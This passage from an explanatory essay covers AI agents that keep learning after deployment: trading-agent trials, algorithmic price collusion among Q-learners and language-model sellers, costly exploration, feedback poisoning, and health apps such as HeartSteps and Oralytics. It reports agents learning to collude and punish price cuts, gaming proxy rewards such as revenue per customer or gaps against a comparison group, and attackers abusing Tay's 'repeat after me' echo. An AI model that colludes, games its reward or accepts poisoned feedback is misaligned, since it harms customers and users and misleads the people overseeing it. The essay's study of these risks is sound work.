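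In a much larger trial, 3,505 agents, each funded by its user, traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in a market of 12 joke tokens (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*). The median agent finished with 49% of its starting value, and 16.2% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so about 30 trades of an agent's whole balance would have halved it even if prices had not moved. In total, users withdrew 92% as much cryptocurrency as they had deposited, so large accounts may have done better than small ones, or a minority may have won much of what the others lost.

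This trial is the best live evidence of agents crowding into the same trades. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, peaking at 441 purchases a minute. Of the 908 agents that bought it on its launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those were losing money on it. The agents' holdings also grew more alike over the three weeks. They all ran the same language model, and nothing in the published record suggests that any of them bought in order to sell to the others.

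None of these agents learned from its profits. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes models used without training for the task. Nof1 wanted to compare their habits, such as how much risk they took and how long they held a position. The 3,505 agents also ran a fixed model. An earlier paper on that trial, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), measured how reliably agents turned their users' instructions into valid trades. Barton and colleagues have since trained a model to imitate recorded sessions, but they describe reinforcement learning on the live record only as a next step.

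No public case shows a live agent learning to manipulate a market from its own profits. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because these trials were unlikely to reveal it. The models were not being trained, and those in Nof1's trial could only buy, bet on a price fall, hold or close a position, so they couldn't place and cancel misleading bids. Their orders were also small. One of Claude's larger positions was worth about $69,000, which is trivial in the Bitcoin market.

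Some trials that use live prices leave out price impact. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) gave its agents $10,000 each in simulated money, so their orders never reached the market. In a second, longer trial by Barton and colleagues, most trades were also simulated and were filled at the current price regardless of size. That group of agents also lost money overall.

### Noise, few independent trials and fading profits

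Profit over a short period is weak evidence of skill. Halfway through Alpha Arena's first season, two models were well ahead. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated random trading in the same assets and found that random trades did as well as the leader about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, there is about a 47% chance that at least one would do as well. After the halfway point, prices reversed and the two models lost most of their gains.

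Wang found that even in a backtest, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period was 8.7 points. Across 91 runs of six models, no agent showed a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. In the median run, that exposure accounted for 78% of the return. An agent rewarded for raw profit in a rising market would largely learn to hold more shares.

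Collecting more trades doesn't solve the problem, because 100,000 trades made on one day all depend on the same market. Cursor, by contrast, can collect reactions to 100,000 edits from programmers who mostly work independently. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, as if they had counted every observation six times. In one comparison, two set-ups that were identical except for schedules 15 minutes apart ended at −$88 and +$21.

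Suppose an agent beats the market by 5% a year on average, and its yearly result relative to the market typically varies by 20 points. The random error in its average after $T$ years is $20/\sqrt{T}$, so the advantage is twice the error only after 64 years. Agents that trade more often on many unrelated patterns can show their skill sooner. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models over 50 trading days, but models released later cannot trade those same days live.

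By the time an agent has enough evidence, the opportunity may also be gone. In Wang's data from 2026, a headline's remaining effect an hour after publication was not measurably above zero. Agents in Barton and colleagues' second trial often bought after a price had risen, and on average gained nothing over the next four hours.

The problem gets worse when several firms trade on the same pattern. Suppose a pattern predicts a rise of 0.10%, and each firm that trades on it pushes up the purchase price by 0.02%. Once five firms use the pattern, no profit is left. In a replay, any number of agents could keep earning 0.10% from it. A live agent trained on last month's profits could therefore put more money into a pattern just as other firms' trades were eliminating its profit.

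*Alpha-R1* (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to choose stock-picking signals. In a historical test, the model earned 32% to 60% a year beyond what its market exposure explained. The signals it could choose from had kept 79% to 91% of their predictive strength since 2021. But no trader in that history was following the model's choices, so the test can't show how long the profits would have lasted if someone had been.

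Successful traders have good reason not to publish such a test. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading program he tracks has shown a lasting advantage. According to ThinkAdvisor, he also expects that when such programs start to work, the public will not hear about it for some time.

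## Several learners in one market

Byrd's spoofing agent misled traders whose programs stayed fixed however much they lost. In a live market, an agent's rivals may also be learning. What the agent earns from an action then depends on what they have learned so far, which keeps changing.

Suppose two rival shops' pricing programs both test a lower price for a kettle in the same week. One program cuts its price from €50 to €45, but sales barely rise because the rival's price has fallen too. The program doesn't account for the rival's cut, so it wrongly estimates that customers hardly care about price. More data won't necessarily correct the estimate, because the rival's program will learn from its own test and change its prices again while that data is being collected.

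Under fixed rules, Q-learning eventually finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every situation. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that when several Q-learners face each other, no general theorem shows that they will settle down or that any of them will find a good policy. The paper therefore studies such learners by having them compete in a simulated market. Sellers that learn from their profits may find that they earn more if they stop competing, whereas models that compete for an audience may mislead people to win.

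### A pricing game with two benchmarks

The simulated market has two sellers with similar but not identical products. In each period, both set a price at the same time, customers choose, and each seller then sees both prices. If seller $i$ charges $p_i$, its sales are

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is $(p_i-1)q_i$.

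At the competitive benchmark, a Nash equilibrium, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. Each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 per period. At the monopoly benchmark, a single owner of both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 per period on each.

If both sellers charge 1.93, each is tempted to undercut the other. A seller that drops its price to 1.66 raises its profit from 0.338 to 0.412 for that period, while its rival's profit falls to 0.20. High prices can therefore last only if a price cut costs the seller something later. Suppose the rival answers a cut by charging the competitive price forever. The seller that cut its price gains 0.074 once and loses 0.115 in every later period. If $\delta$ is the value of a unit of profit next period relative to one now, the cut fails to pay when

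$$0.074<0.115\times\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is true for any $\delta$ above about 0.39. Sellers need only moderate patience to keep prices high, provided each expects the other to retaliate.

To compare results, Calvano and colleagues place the sellers' average profit $\Pi$ between the two benchmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{\Pi-\Pi_{\text{comp}}}{\Pi_{\text{mono}}-\Pi_{\text{comp}}}$$

This profit index is 0% at the competitive benchmark and 100% at the monopoly benchmark. For example, an average profit of 0.32 gives an index of about 85%.

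### Sellers that learn to punish a price cut

Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the period before. It kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much it would earn, now and later, by charging price $a$ after seeing prices $s$. After each period it updated one estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\Pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the newest result and $s'$ is the pair of prices just charged. The sellers picked prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their estimates. They had no information about the demand formula, could not communicate, and were not instructed to cooperate.

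Across a wide range of settings, the sellers ended up with a profit index of 70% to 90%. In the main experiment, the index was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers that failed to learn might also overcharge. Economists use the word only for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded.

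In a common case, both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78. When one was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced that seller's discounted total profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers went below the reduced price before returning. This is consistent with punishment, and would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

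Two further tests support this reading. Profits fell close to the competitive level when sellers had no memory, and so couldn't punish anyone. Profits also fell to near that level when sellers gave little weight to future profits, which made punishment a weak deterrent.

The simulated sellers learned very slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years at one price every five minutes, though profits began to rise much earlier. The cooperation they learned also depended heavily on the partner. When trained sellers faced new rivals, the index fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original time. A company could therefore shorten the live learning a good deal by training sellers in a sandbox first, but some live learning would still be needed.

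### Trading agents that collude by trading less

Traders with private information can collude by trading less, much as sellers collude by charging more. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth €10 more than its price, and each unit bought raises the price by €1. If they buy $x_1$ and $x_2$ units, the first earns $x_1(10-x_1-x_2)$. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given the other's purchase, each buys about 3.33 units and earns about €11.11, and the price rises by about €6.67. If each buys only 2.5 units, each earns €12.50, but the price rises by €5, so it reflects half of what the traders know instead of two thirds.

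Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this market. Several Q-learning agents knew the asset's true value and traded alongside noise traders who bought and sold at random, investors who responded to the price but not to news about the asset's value, and a market maker who set the price. The agents couldn't communicate, but they learned, in two different ways, to earn more than they would have under competition.

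In some markets the agents learned to punish each other for not cooperating. They can't see each other's orders, so they watch the price. When it moves much further than expected, they all trade aggressively for a while, and their profits fall. In the example above, a trader that stops cooperating does best by buying 3.75 units, which raises the price by €6.25 instead of €5. The other trader can detect the difference if random orders move the price by a few cents, but not if they move it by several euros.

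Dou and colleagues prove that even when there is little noise, this kind of punishment fails if price efficiency is high, meaning that the price stays close to the best estimate of the asset's value. The traders need the price to be informative enough to reveal an aggressive rival. They also need their own orders to move it little enough that they can still profit from what they know. Both conditions can hold only when noise and price efficiency are low.

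When either is high, the agents still earned excess profits, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose aggressive trading earns either €40 or −€20 with equal probability, an average of €10, and cautious trading always earns €8. An agent starts with correct estimates and gives each new result a weight of 0.5. If its first aggressive trade loses, its estimate for aggressive trading drops from €10 to −€5. It switches to cautious trading and, unless it experiments, never corrects the mistake, like the video site that stopped showing video B after one missed click. If the first trade wins, the estimate rises to €25, but a loss on the second trade brings it down to €2.5, also below €8. With a weight of only 0.05, a loss on the first trade would leave the estimate at €8.5, and the agent would keep trading aggressively.

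A single trader that made this mistake would lose by it. But when all the informed agents make it, they trade less in total, the price gives away less of what they know, and each earns more than under competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". The two routes respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Appears when | noise and price efficiency are both low | either one is high |
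| Profit comes mainly from | investors who ignore news about value | noise traders |
| Effect of less noise | more collusion | less collusion |
| Effect of more patient agents | more collusion | little change |

Under both kinds of collusion, prices became less informative and strayed further from the asset's value. All of this evidence comes from simulations in which every agent ran the same algorithm with the same settings. The researchers think this similarity makes both kinds of collusion easier but isn't essential.

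### Petrol stations in Germany

The best live evidence comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time so that drivers can compare prices, and rival stations can use the same data. Pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how it affected margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices).

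No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from how prices behaved. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, explain the method in a summary with the same title. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to rivals, its sensitivity to oil prices, and its sensitivity to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes happened within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the software's arrival.

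Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, such as by having better managers. To keep such differences from distorting the estimate as much, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations regardless of conditions at any one of them. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

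The increase depended on competition. Stations with no local rival had no detectable gain. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov's version accepted for publication put that rise at almost 40% over markets where no station adopted, while an early working paper gave 28%. Assad and colleagues' draft of December 2020 estimated a 38% rise for two-station markets, equal to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

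This pattern makes innocent explanations less likely. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, it should also help a station that has no rivals or adopts it alone. Once all the stations in a market had adopted, each also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise, which resembles punishment for cutting prices. In the 2020 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests gradual learning.

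The study identified adopters partly by how quickly they responded, so it was bound to find that adopters respond quickly. But this method doesn't explain why the stations matched price cuts and not price rises.

The researchers could not observe how the software worked or which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same program, it might have aligned their prices without either station's software learning to punish the other. In the United States, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits by mid-2023 alleging that landlords similarly coordinated rents through software from RealPage. The German study is good evidence that margins rise when all the local rivals adopt pricing software, but it can't show that independent learners discovered collusion by trial and error.

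### Collusion or a mistake in learning

Researchers disagree about whether the simulated sellers collude at all. Jun Yeong Lee reviews the main objections in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to too little exploration, and Banchio and Mantegazza attribute them to the structure of the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm also learns from prices it did not charge, by calculating what it would have earned at those prices.

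In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Asker's team to how the algorithms explore. They argue that sellers that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. For the original market, the researchers' tests with forced price cuts are strong evidence of this. Even there, both sellers had found a best reply to each other in only about half of the sessions, but their mistakes reduced profit by just 0.2% or so on average.

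High prices can also arise without punishment. Q-learning is slow and awkward to use, and many companies do something simpler. They estimate from past sales how demand depends on their own price, then charge the price that is best according to that estimate. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses sellers that do this and leave their rivals' prices out of the calculation.

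Take two sellers with no costs, each of which sells

$$q=60-3p+p_{\text{rival}}$$

The competitive price is 12 and the monopoly price is 15. If a seller raises its price by 1 and its rival's price stays put, it loses 3 sales. But suppose that in its records the rival's price has tended to rise by $\rho$ whenever its own rose by 1. The seller then sees a loss of only $3-\rho$ and concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. If both sellers make this error, they settle at

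$$p=\frac{60}{5-\rho}$$

The two sellers charge 12 when their prices move independently ($\rho=0$) and the monopoly price of 15 when their prices move in step ($\rho=1$). They reach the monopoly price even though neither is trying to cooperate or retaliate.

Sellers' prices can start to move together without coordination. In Baek and colleagues' model, the sellers first test random prices independently and then follow their estimates. If they tested similar prices on the same side of the competitive price, their estimates lead them to move their prices in the same direction, and both sellers record this shared movement. In the idealised case where both sellers' test prices have the same average, starting at 10 would lead to 15, while starting at 13 would leave them at 13. High prices also appeared under more realistic conditions in simulations based on the Boston rental market.

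Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that this mechanism would last. In their model, sellers that ignore rivals' prices reach the competitive price if they keep testing random prices at a steady rate. Steady testing gives each seller new examples in which its own price moved and its rival's did not. If the testing fades too quickly, where prices end up depends on chance. In three of their simulated runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between.

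Steady testing costs money, because most test prices are worse than the best one. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its estimates avoids this lasting cost and earns more than sellers that don't. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller would choose to include them, and that prices would then become competitive. This is a good argument against collusion by miscalculation, but it applies less to learned punishment, because the sellers in their model maximise only their immediate revenue and so have no reason to punish anyone. The mechanism Baek and colleagues describe also fits the German petrol stations poorly, because the software there could apparently use competitors' prices.

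Whether better learners would compete depends on what "better" means. A common standard in computer science, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews, is regret. This is the amount by which a learner fell short of the best single action in hindsight, averaged over $n$ periods:

$$\text{Regret}=\frac1n\Big[\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Pi_t(p)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Pi_t(p_t)\Big]$$

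In Calvano's market, two sellers that always charge 1.93 fail this standard, because each would have earned 0.074 more per period by charging 1.66 if the rival's prices had stayed the same. An algorithm whose regret shrinks to zero therefore can't keep charging 1.93 against a rival that does the same. But the calculation leaves out the retaliation a price cut would have provoked, so a seller can meet the standard and still earn less than one that colludes.

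### Sellers that run different language models

Competing companies may buy their pricing software from different suppliers, so results for identical algorithms may not carry over to real markets. Lee tested this with language models in a four-seller version of Calvano's market. The models were the cheapest versions from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to use as little reasoning as each supplier allowed. Lee told them to maximise long-run profit. Their weights never changed, so the models could learn only from a table of the last 20 periods and two short notes they wrote to themselves.

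Lee ran each mix of models 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. These are the averages for the last 50 periods in most of the mixes:

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
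| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT result shows a weakness of the profit index. The sellers earned less than they would have under competition, mostly because their prices had risen so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits could mistake this for a competitive market.

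Mixing the models did not reliably bring prices down. The index averaged 31% across mixed markets and 40% across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model came close to competition, but Gemini and Claude together were more collusive than either alone. No mixed market differed significantly from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the effect of any particular mix is uncertain.

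Punishment also seems to explain little of the high prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both usually cut their prices quickly and then mostly stopped changing them. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. In four runs, the Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00 throughout and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing a stable, cooperative equilibrium in their notes. This looks more like a habit of leaving prices alone than like the strategies that Calvano's sellers learned.

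A seller can exploit rivals that open with a high price by slightly undercutting them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit index of 87%, against 59% for the Gemini sellers, even though Gemini's high opening price had helped keep prices high. Companies that chose their pricing model by its profits might therefore switch from Gemini to DeepSeek, but when all four sellers ran DeepSeek, the index was only 24%.

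## Learning without a reset, on real people and real money

Sellers that keep testing random prices lose money on most of the tests. Any agent that learns by trial and error has a similar problem, because it has to explore by trying actions it doesn't yet know to be good. Exploring in a sandbox uses up computing time, but in a live environment the bad actions also hurt the people they affect.

Suppose a customer-service agent solves 80% of problems with its usual reply and tries a new one that in fact solves only 70%. It has to try each reply on about 150 customers before the gap is twice the random error. By then, about 15 people have left with a problem that the usual reply would have solved, and what the agent learned helps only later customers.

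Language models need far more attempts. Amazon's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* gives the example of a batch of 128 tasks with 8 attempts at each, or 1,024 runs for a single update. Each run makes several tool calls, and Amazon warns that if those calls went to live systems, an agent learning by trial and error would issue refunds, delete records and start processes that nobody intended. To use invented figures, if 1% of runs issued a mistaken $50 refund, each update would cost about $500, and 200 updates about $100,000. Eight attempts at one real customer's request would also interfere with each other, since one might issue the refund before another tried to.

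Amazon therefore recommends training in an isolated copy of the company's systems. Tools that only look things up replay recorded answers, and tools that change something work on temporary data that the software deletes after each run. This also keeps the reward consistent, because live data change, so the same sequence of actions can score differently from one day to the next. The advice suits a company that is training an agent from scratch. But a copy can't reproduce how people respond over weeks, which is one reason some developers let an agent keep learning after deployment.

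### Actions that cannot be taken back

Engineers often judge an agent by its average reward. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that a long-run average is only meaningful if it doesn't depend on where the agent started. That condition fails when a breakdown is permanent or a user leaves for good.

Suppose a service has 1,000 customers who each bring in €1 a day. A pushier agent raises that to €1.10 but drives away 1% of the remaining customers every day. After 30 days, only 740 customers are left and daily revenue has fallen from €1,000 to €814. If the agent is rewarded for revenue per current customer, its reward stays 10% higher despite the loss. Restoring the old agent would not bring the customers back, just as switching off X's ranking algorithm did not reverse its effect on opinions.

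Rare disasters are especially hard to learn about by trial and error. If an action causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, an agent that has used it 5,000 times has a 61% chance of never having seen the harm. Behdin and colleagues note that agents may treat such events as impossible.

Designers can instead forbid a dangerous action from the start. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk. The app never sends a suggestion when sensors indicate that the user may be driving. Its reward depends on the user's steps over the next half hour, so the reward could not have measured the danger of distracting a driver.

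### Lessons that expire

Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Google's PEARL trial tested daily messages that encouraged Fitbit users to walk more, and about a quarter of the participants got no messages. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report that even this group went from 5,660 steps a day before the study to 6,050 in the first month, then fell to 5,949 in the second. The season or knowing they were in a study may have affected how much they walked.

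In one group of the trial, a learning agent chose the messages people received, and its reward was the change in a person's steps from before the study. In the first month, that reward would have included roughly 7% extra walking even if the agent had done nothing. A type of message it used mostly in the second month would also look about 100 steps worse than one it used mostly in the first, though neither message caused the difference. The agent took people's recent steps into account, which should remove some of this error.

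A learner can cope with change by giving each new result a fixed weight $\alpha$, as Q-learning does, so that older results count for less and less. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight of a result halves after about seven further results, and the random error of the estimate is 23% of a single result's. With $\alpha=0.01$, halving takes 69 results and the error is 7%. So an agent that forgets quickly adapts quickly but is more easily misled by chance. An agent that weights all results equally is less easily misled, but it adapts slowly. If an action worked 60% of the time for 1,000 attempts and has worked 40% of the time since, the agent's estimate after another 1,000 attempts is still 50%.

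An agent's own actions can make what it has learned out of date. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that in the first HeartSteps trial, which lasted 42 days, the effect of walking suggestions was no longer detectable by day 29, probably because people had got used to them. A two-week trial could have led the designers to send suggestions indefinitely.

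### Hostile and fake feedback

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. Some of Tay's worst posts only repeated what users had typed, because they had found that it would echo anything after "repeat after me", though people often describe Tay as a model that learned hatred from the public. Microsoft published too little about Tay's design to show how many of its other abusive posts came from learning.

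An echo reaches only the people who see that post, whereas feedback poisoning, in which attackers submit false reactions for a model to train on, changes how the model answers everyone.

Rare reactions are the easiest to poison. Suppose users give 1,000 hearts to a million messages from Meta's chatbot, including ten hearts to the 10,000 messages that mention a certain product. If 100 fake accounts each add one heart to a message that mentions the product, those messages get eleven times as many hearts, but the total rises by only 10%, so an engineer watching the total might not notice. A limit of one heart per account would not help. Meta trained on a fixed set of past conversations, which leaves time to look for such patterns, but a company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, has much less time.

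### Groups that affect each other

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. This is often false in a marketplace, because both groups compete for the same customers. Statisticians call this problem *interference*.

Suppose a pricing agent runs half the shops on a website, and each half would otherwise sell 1,000 items. During the test, the agent's shops sell 1,065 and the others sell 968, so the agent appears to raise sales by 10%. But 32 of the agent's 65 extra sales came from the other shops, and only 33 are new. If every shop used the agent, there would be no other shops to take sales from, and total sales would rise by about 3%.

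More generally, if the agent's shops gain a fraction $g$ and a share $s$ of that gain comes from the comparison group, then

$$\text{apparent gain}=\frac{1+g}{1-sg}-1,\qquad \text{real gain}=(1-s)g$$

If all the extra sales come from the comparison group ($s=1$), a 4.8% gain looks like 10%, though the agent has added no sales overall. The error is worse if the gap between the groups is also the agent's reward. A new sale widens the gap by one, but a sale taken from the comparison group widens it by two, so training would favour taking sales over creating them.

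In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft launched an agent that learns, while in use, which driver to send to each passenger. Behdin and colleagues describe the launch as the first documented case of its kind. Every match moves a driver, which changes who is available for the next passenger, including passengers in a comparison group. To deal with this interference, Lyft ran *switchback* tests, alternating between the old and new policies so that everyone in the market was under the same one at any given time.

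In a switchback test, the previous policy still affects the start of each period, because it determined where the drivers are. If that effect lasts 15 minutes, it distorts a quarter of every one-hour period but only 6% of every four-hour period. However, a four-week test fits 672 one-hour periods and only 168 four-hour ones, so using the longer periods roughly doubles the random error.

Lyft's engineers reported that the agent let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. They also wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

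### Health trials that learn while they run

Medical researchers have run learning agents on people under much stricter rules. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance, and a trial becomes hard to replicate if staff keep adjusting the algorithm. The designers must therefore decide beforehand what the agent may do and what happens when something breaks.

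In its second and third trials, HeartSteps decided five times a day whether to send a walking suggestion. Every night it updated its estimate of how much a suggestion would increase each user's walking in different situations. If the estimate for the current situation is $\mu$, with uncertainty $\sigma$, the app sends a suggestion with probability

$$\pi=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

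Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\eta$ is an allowance for the burden of recent messages. For example, if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.10 and $\eta$ is 0.05, the probability is 69%. This method, called Thompson sampling, explores less as evidence reduces the agent's uncertainty.

The designers also kept the probability between 20% and 80%, so a user who never benefits from the suggestions still gets about one a day. In return, the researchers can reweight the log to estimate how a different policy would have done, without giving any single decision a weight above $1/0.2=5$. The weights in a recommender's log can reach 1,000. Gazi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between helping current participants and learning for the next trial. The data can also move some later exploration back into a sandbox. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health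 Deployment* (2026) uses the trial data to build simulated participants for planning the next HeartSteps trial.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, checked whether the HeartSteps algorithm had learned anything about its 91 users. Among the 63 with enough data, the algorithm consistently forecast that suggestions would help 17. The researchers reran it 500 times on simulated versions of the same people in which suggestions had no effect, and no run forecast a benefit for as many as 17. The algorithm also appeared to find that some users responded differently depending on how much they used the app, but this result was no more than chance would produce. The check shows that the algorithm learned, but not that people walked more than they would have with a fixed schedule.

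Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, decided twice a day whether to send a prompt encouraging good brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 79 people who took part for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. The reward was brushing quality, measured in seconds by a sensor in the toothbrush, minus a penalty for prompting people who had recently had many prompts. Because there were only 140 decisions per person, the designers chose to learn one policy from everyone's data and update it weekly. In a later simulation, the shared policy performed about as well as separate policies, averaging 69.7 seconds compared with 69.4.

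The designers had prepared three fallback rules, and they needed all of them:

- Every morning, the system prepared a schedule for 70 days, not just the next decision. During two outages, which affected 23 and 24 people, the phones continued with the last schedule they had received.
- If the system could not build a schedule properly, it chose whether to send each prompt at random, with a probability of one half.
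- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored what it had but did not learn from it.

The monitoring system described in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorted problems by severity. Red alerts covered threats to participants or to essential data, such as far too many prompts. Yellow alerts covered failures that stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green alerts covered faults to be recorded for later analysis. By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red alerts. However, another program had stopped waiting for the algorithm's response and sent some participants blank schedules. Clinic staff caught this because their dashboard showed that few phones had any prompts scheduled. A check on the algorithm alone could have missed the fault, since the algorithm was working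 properly.

Oralytics learned that an evening prompt helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned not to send morning prompts to people who were already brushing almost ideally and using the app. A third apparent finding, about poor brushers in the morning, was consistent with chance. Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main health result to a separate analysis.

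PEARL reports results from a much larger group. Lee and colleagues enrolled 13,463 people and analysed 7,711 of them. One group got no messages, one got random messages, one got messages based on a survey at the start, and one got messages from the learning agent. The table shows how many more daily steps the learning agent's group gained than each of the others.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
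|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Messages based on the survey | +238 | +135 |

Each figure has a random error of about 80 steps. The agent was clearly ahead of every other group in the first month, but only of the group without messages in the second. The researchers had named four main comparisons, all for the second month, and none was statistically significant. The comparison with the group without messages was not one of them. Many people also dropped out or had too little data, and withdrawals were highest in the group without messages, which may have affected the results.

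The trial is good evidence that the agent helped at first, but weaker evidence that it helped because it kept learning. Its choices depended most on age, weight and step count before the study, which the agent treated as fixed. A model trained once on such data and then frozen might have done nearly as well.

### Whether a deployed model should keep learning

Behdin and colleagues argue against the usual practice of training an agent, fixing its policy and retraining it when it gets noticeably worse. They think an agent should never stop learning if it cannot reach the best possible policy and still receives a reward after release. Its own actions change the environment, outside conditions and its owners' goals change, and situations come up that training did not include. They accept that some agents have nothing left to learn, such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

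The main argument for freezing a model is that engineers can test it at length and know that users will get the version they tested. Fake feedback can't alter it, and it can't gradually drift towards asking questions, as Cursor's model did. Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed model isn't safe either, because in a changing world it gets worse until people intervene. That is a good reason to update models, but not to skip reviewing the updates. The researchers acknowledge that periodic retraining is also a way of adapting, but they object that it usually leaves people, not the agent, to decide when and how to update.

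The examples Behdin and colleagues give do not settle the question. The researchers credit continual learning for the improvement in Cursor's autocomplete, but Cursor's figures don't separate the benefit of continued updates from that of a single round of training on users' reactions. They also simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint. A frozen controller failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning did not. But the simulation didn't test an environment that adapts to the controller or sends it false feedback.

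The argument applies only where the reward can be trusted, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. But they count click rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. Agents can raise all three without serving users better, and further learning gives them more opportunity to do so.

How often to update depends on how fast a model goes out of date and how much damage a bad update does. Suppose a model loses a fraction $d$ of a day's revenue for each day of its age, and a share $r$ of updates contain a fault that costs $F$ days' revenue. With an update every $T$ days, the average daily loss is $dT/2+rF/T$, which is lowest at

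$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2rF}{d}}$$

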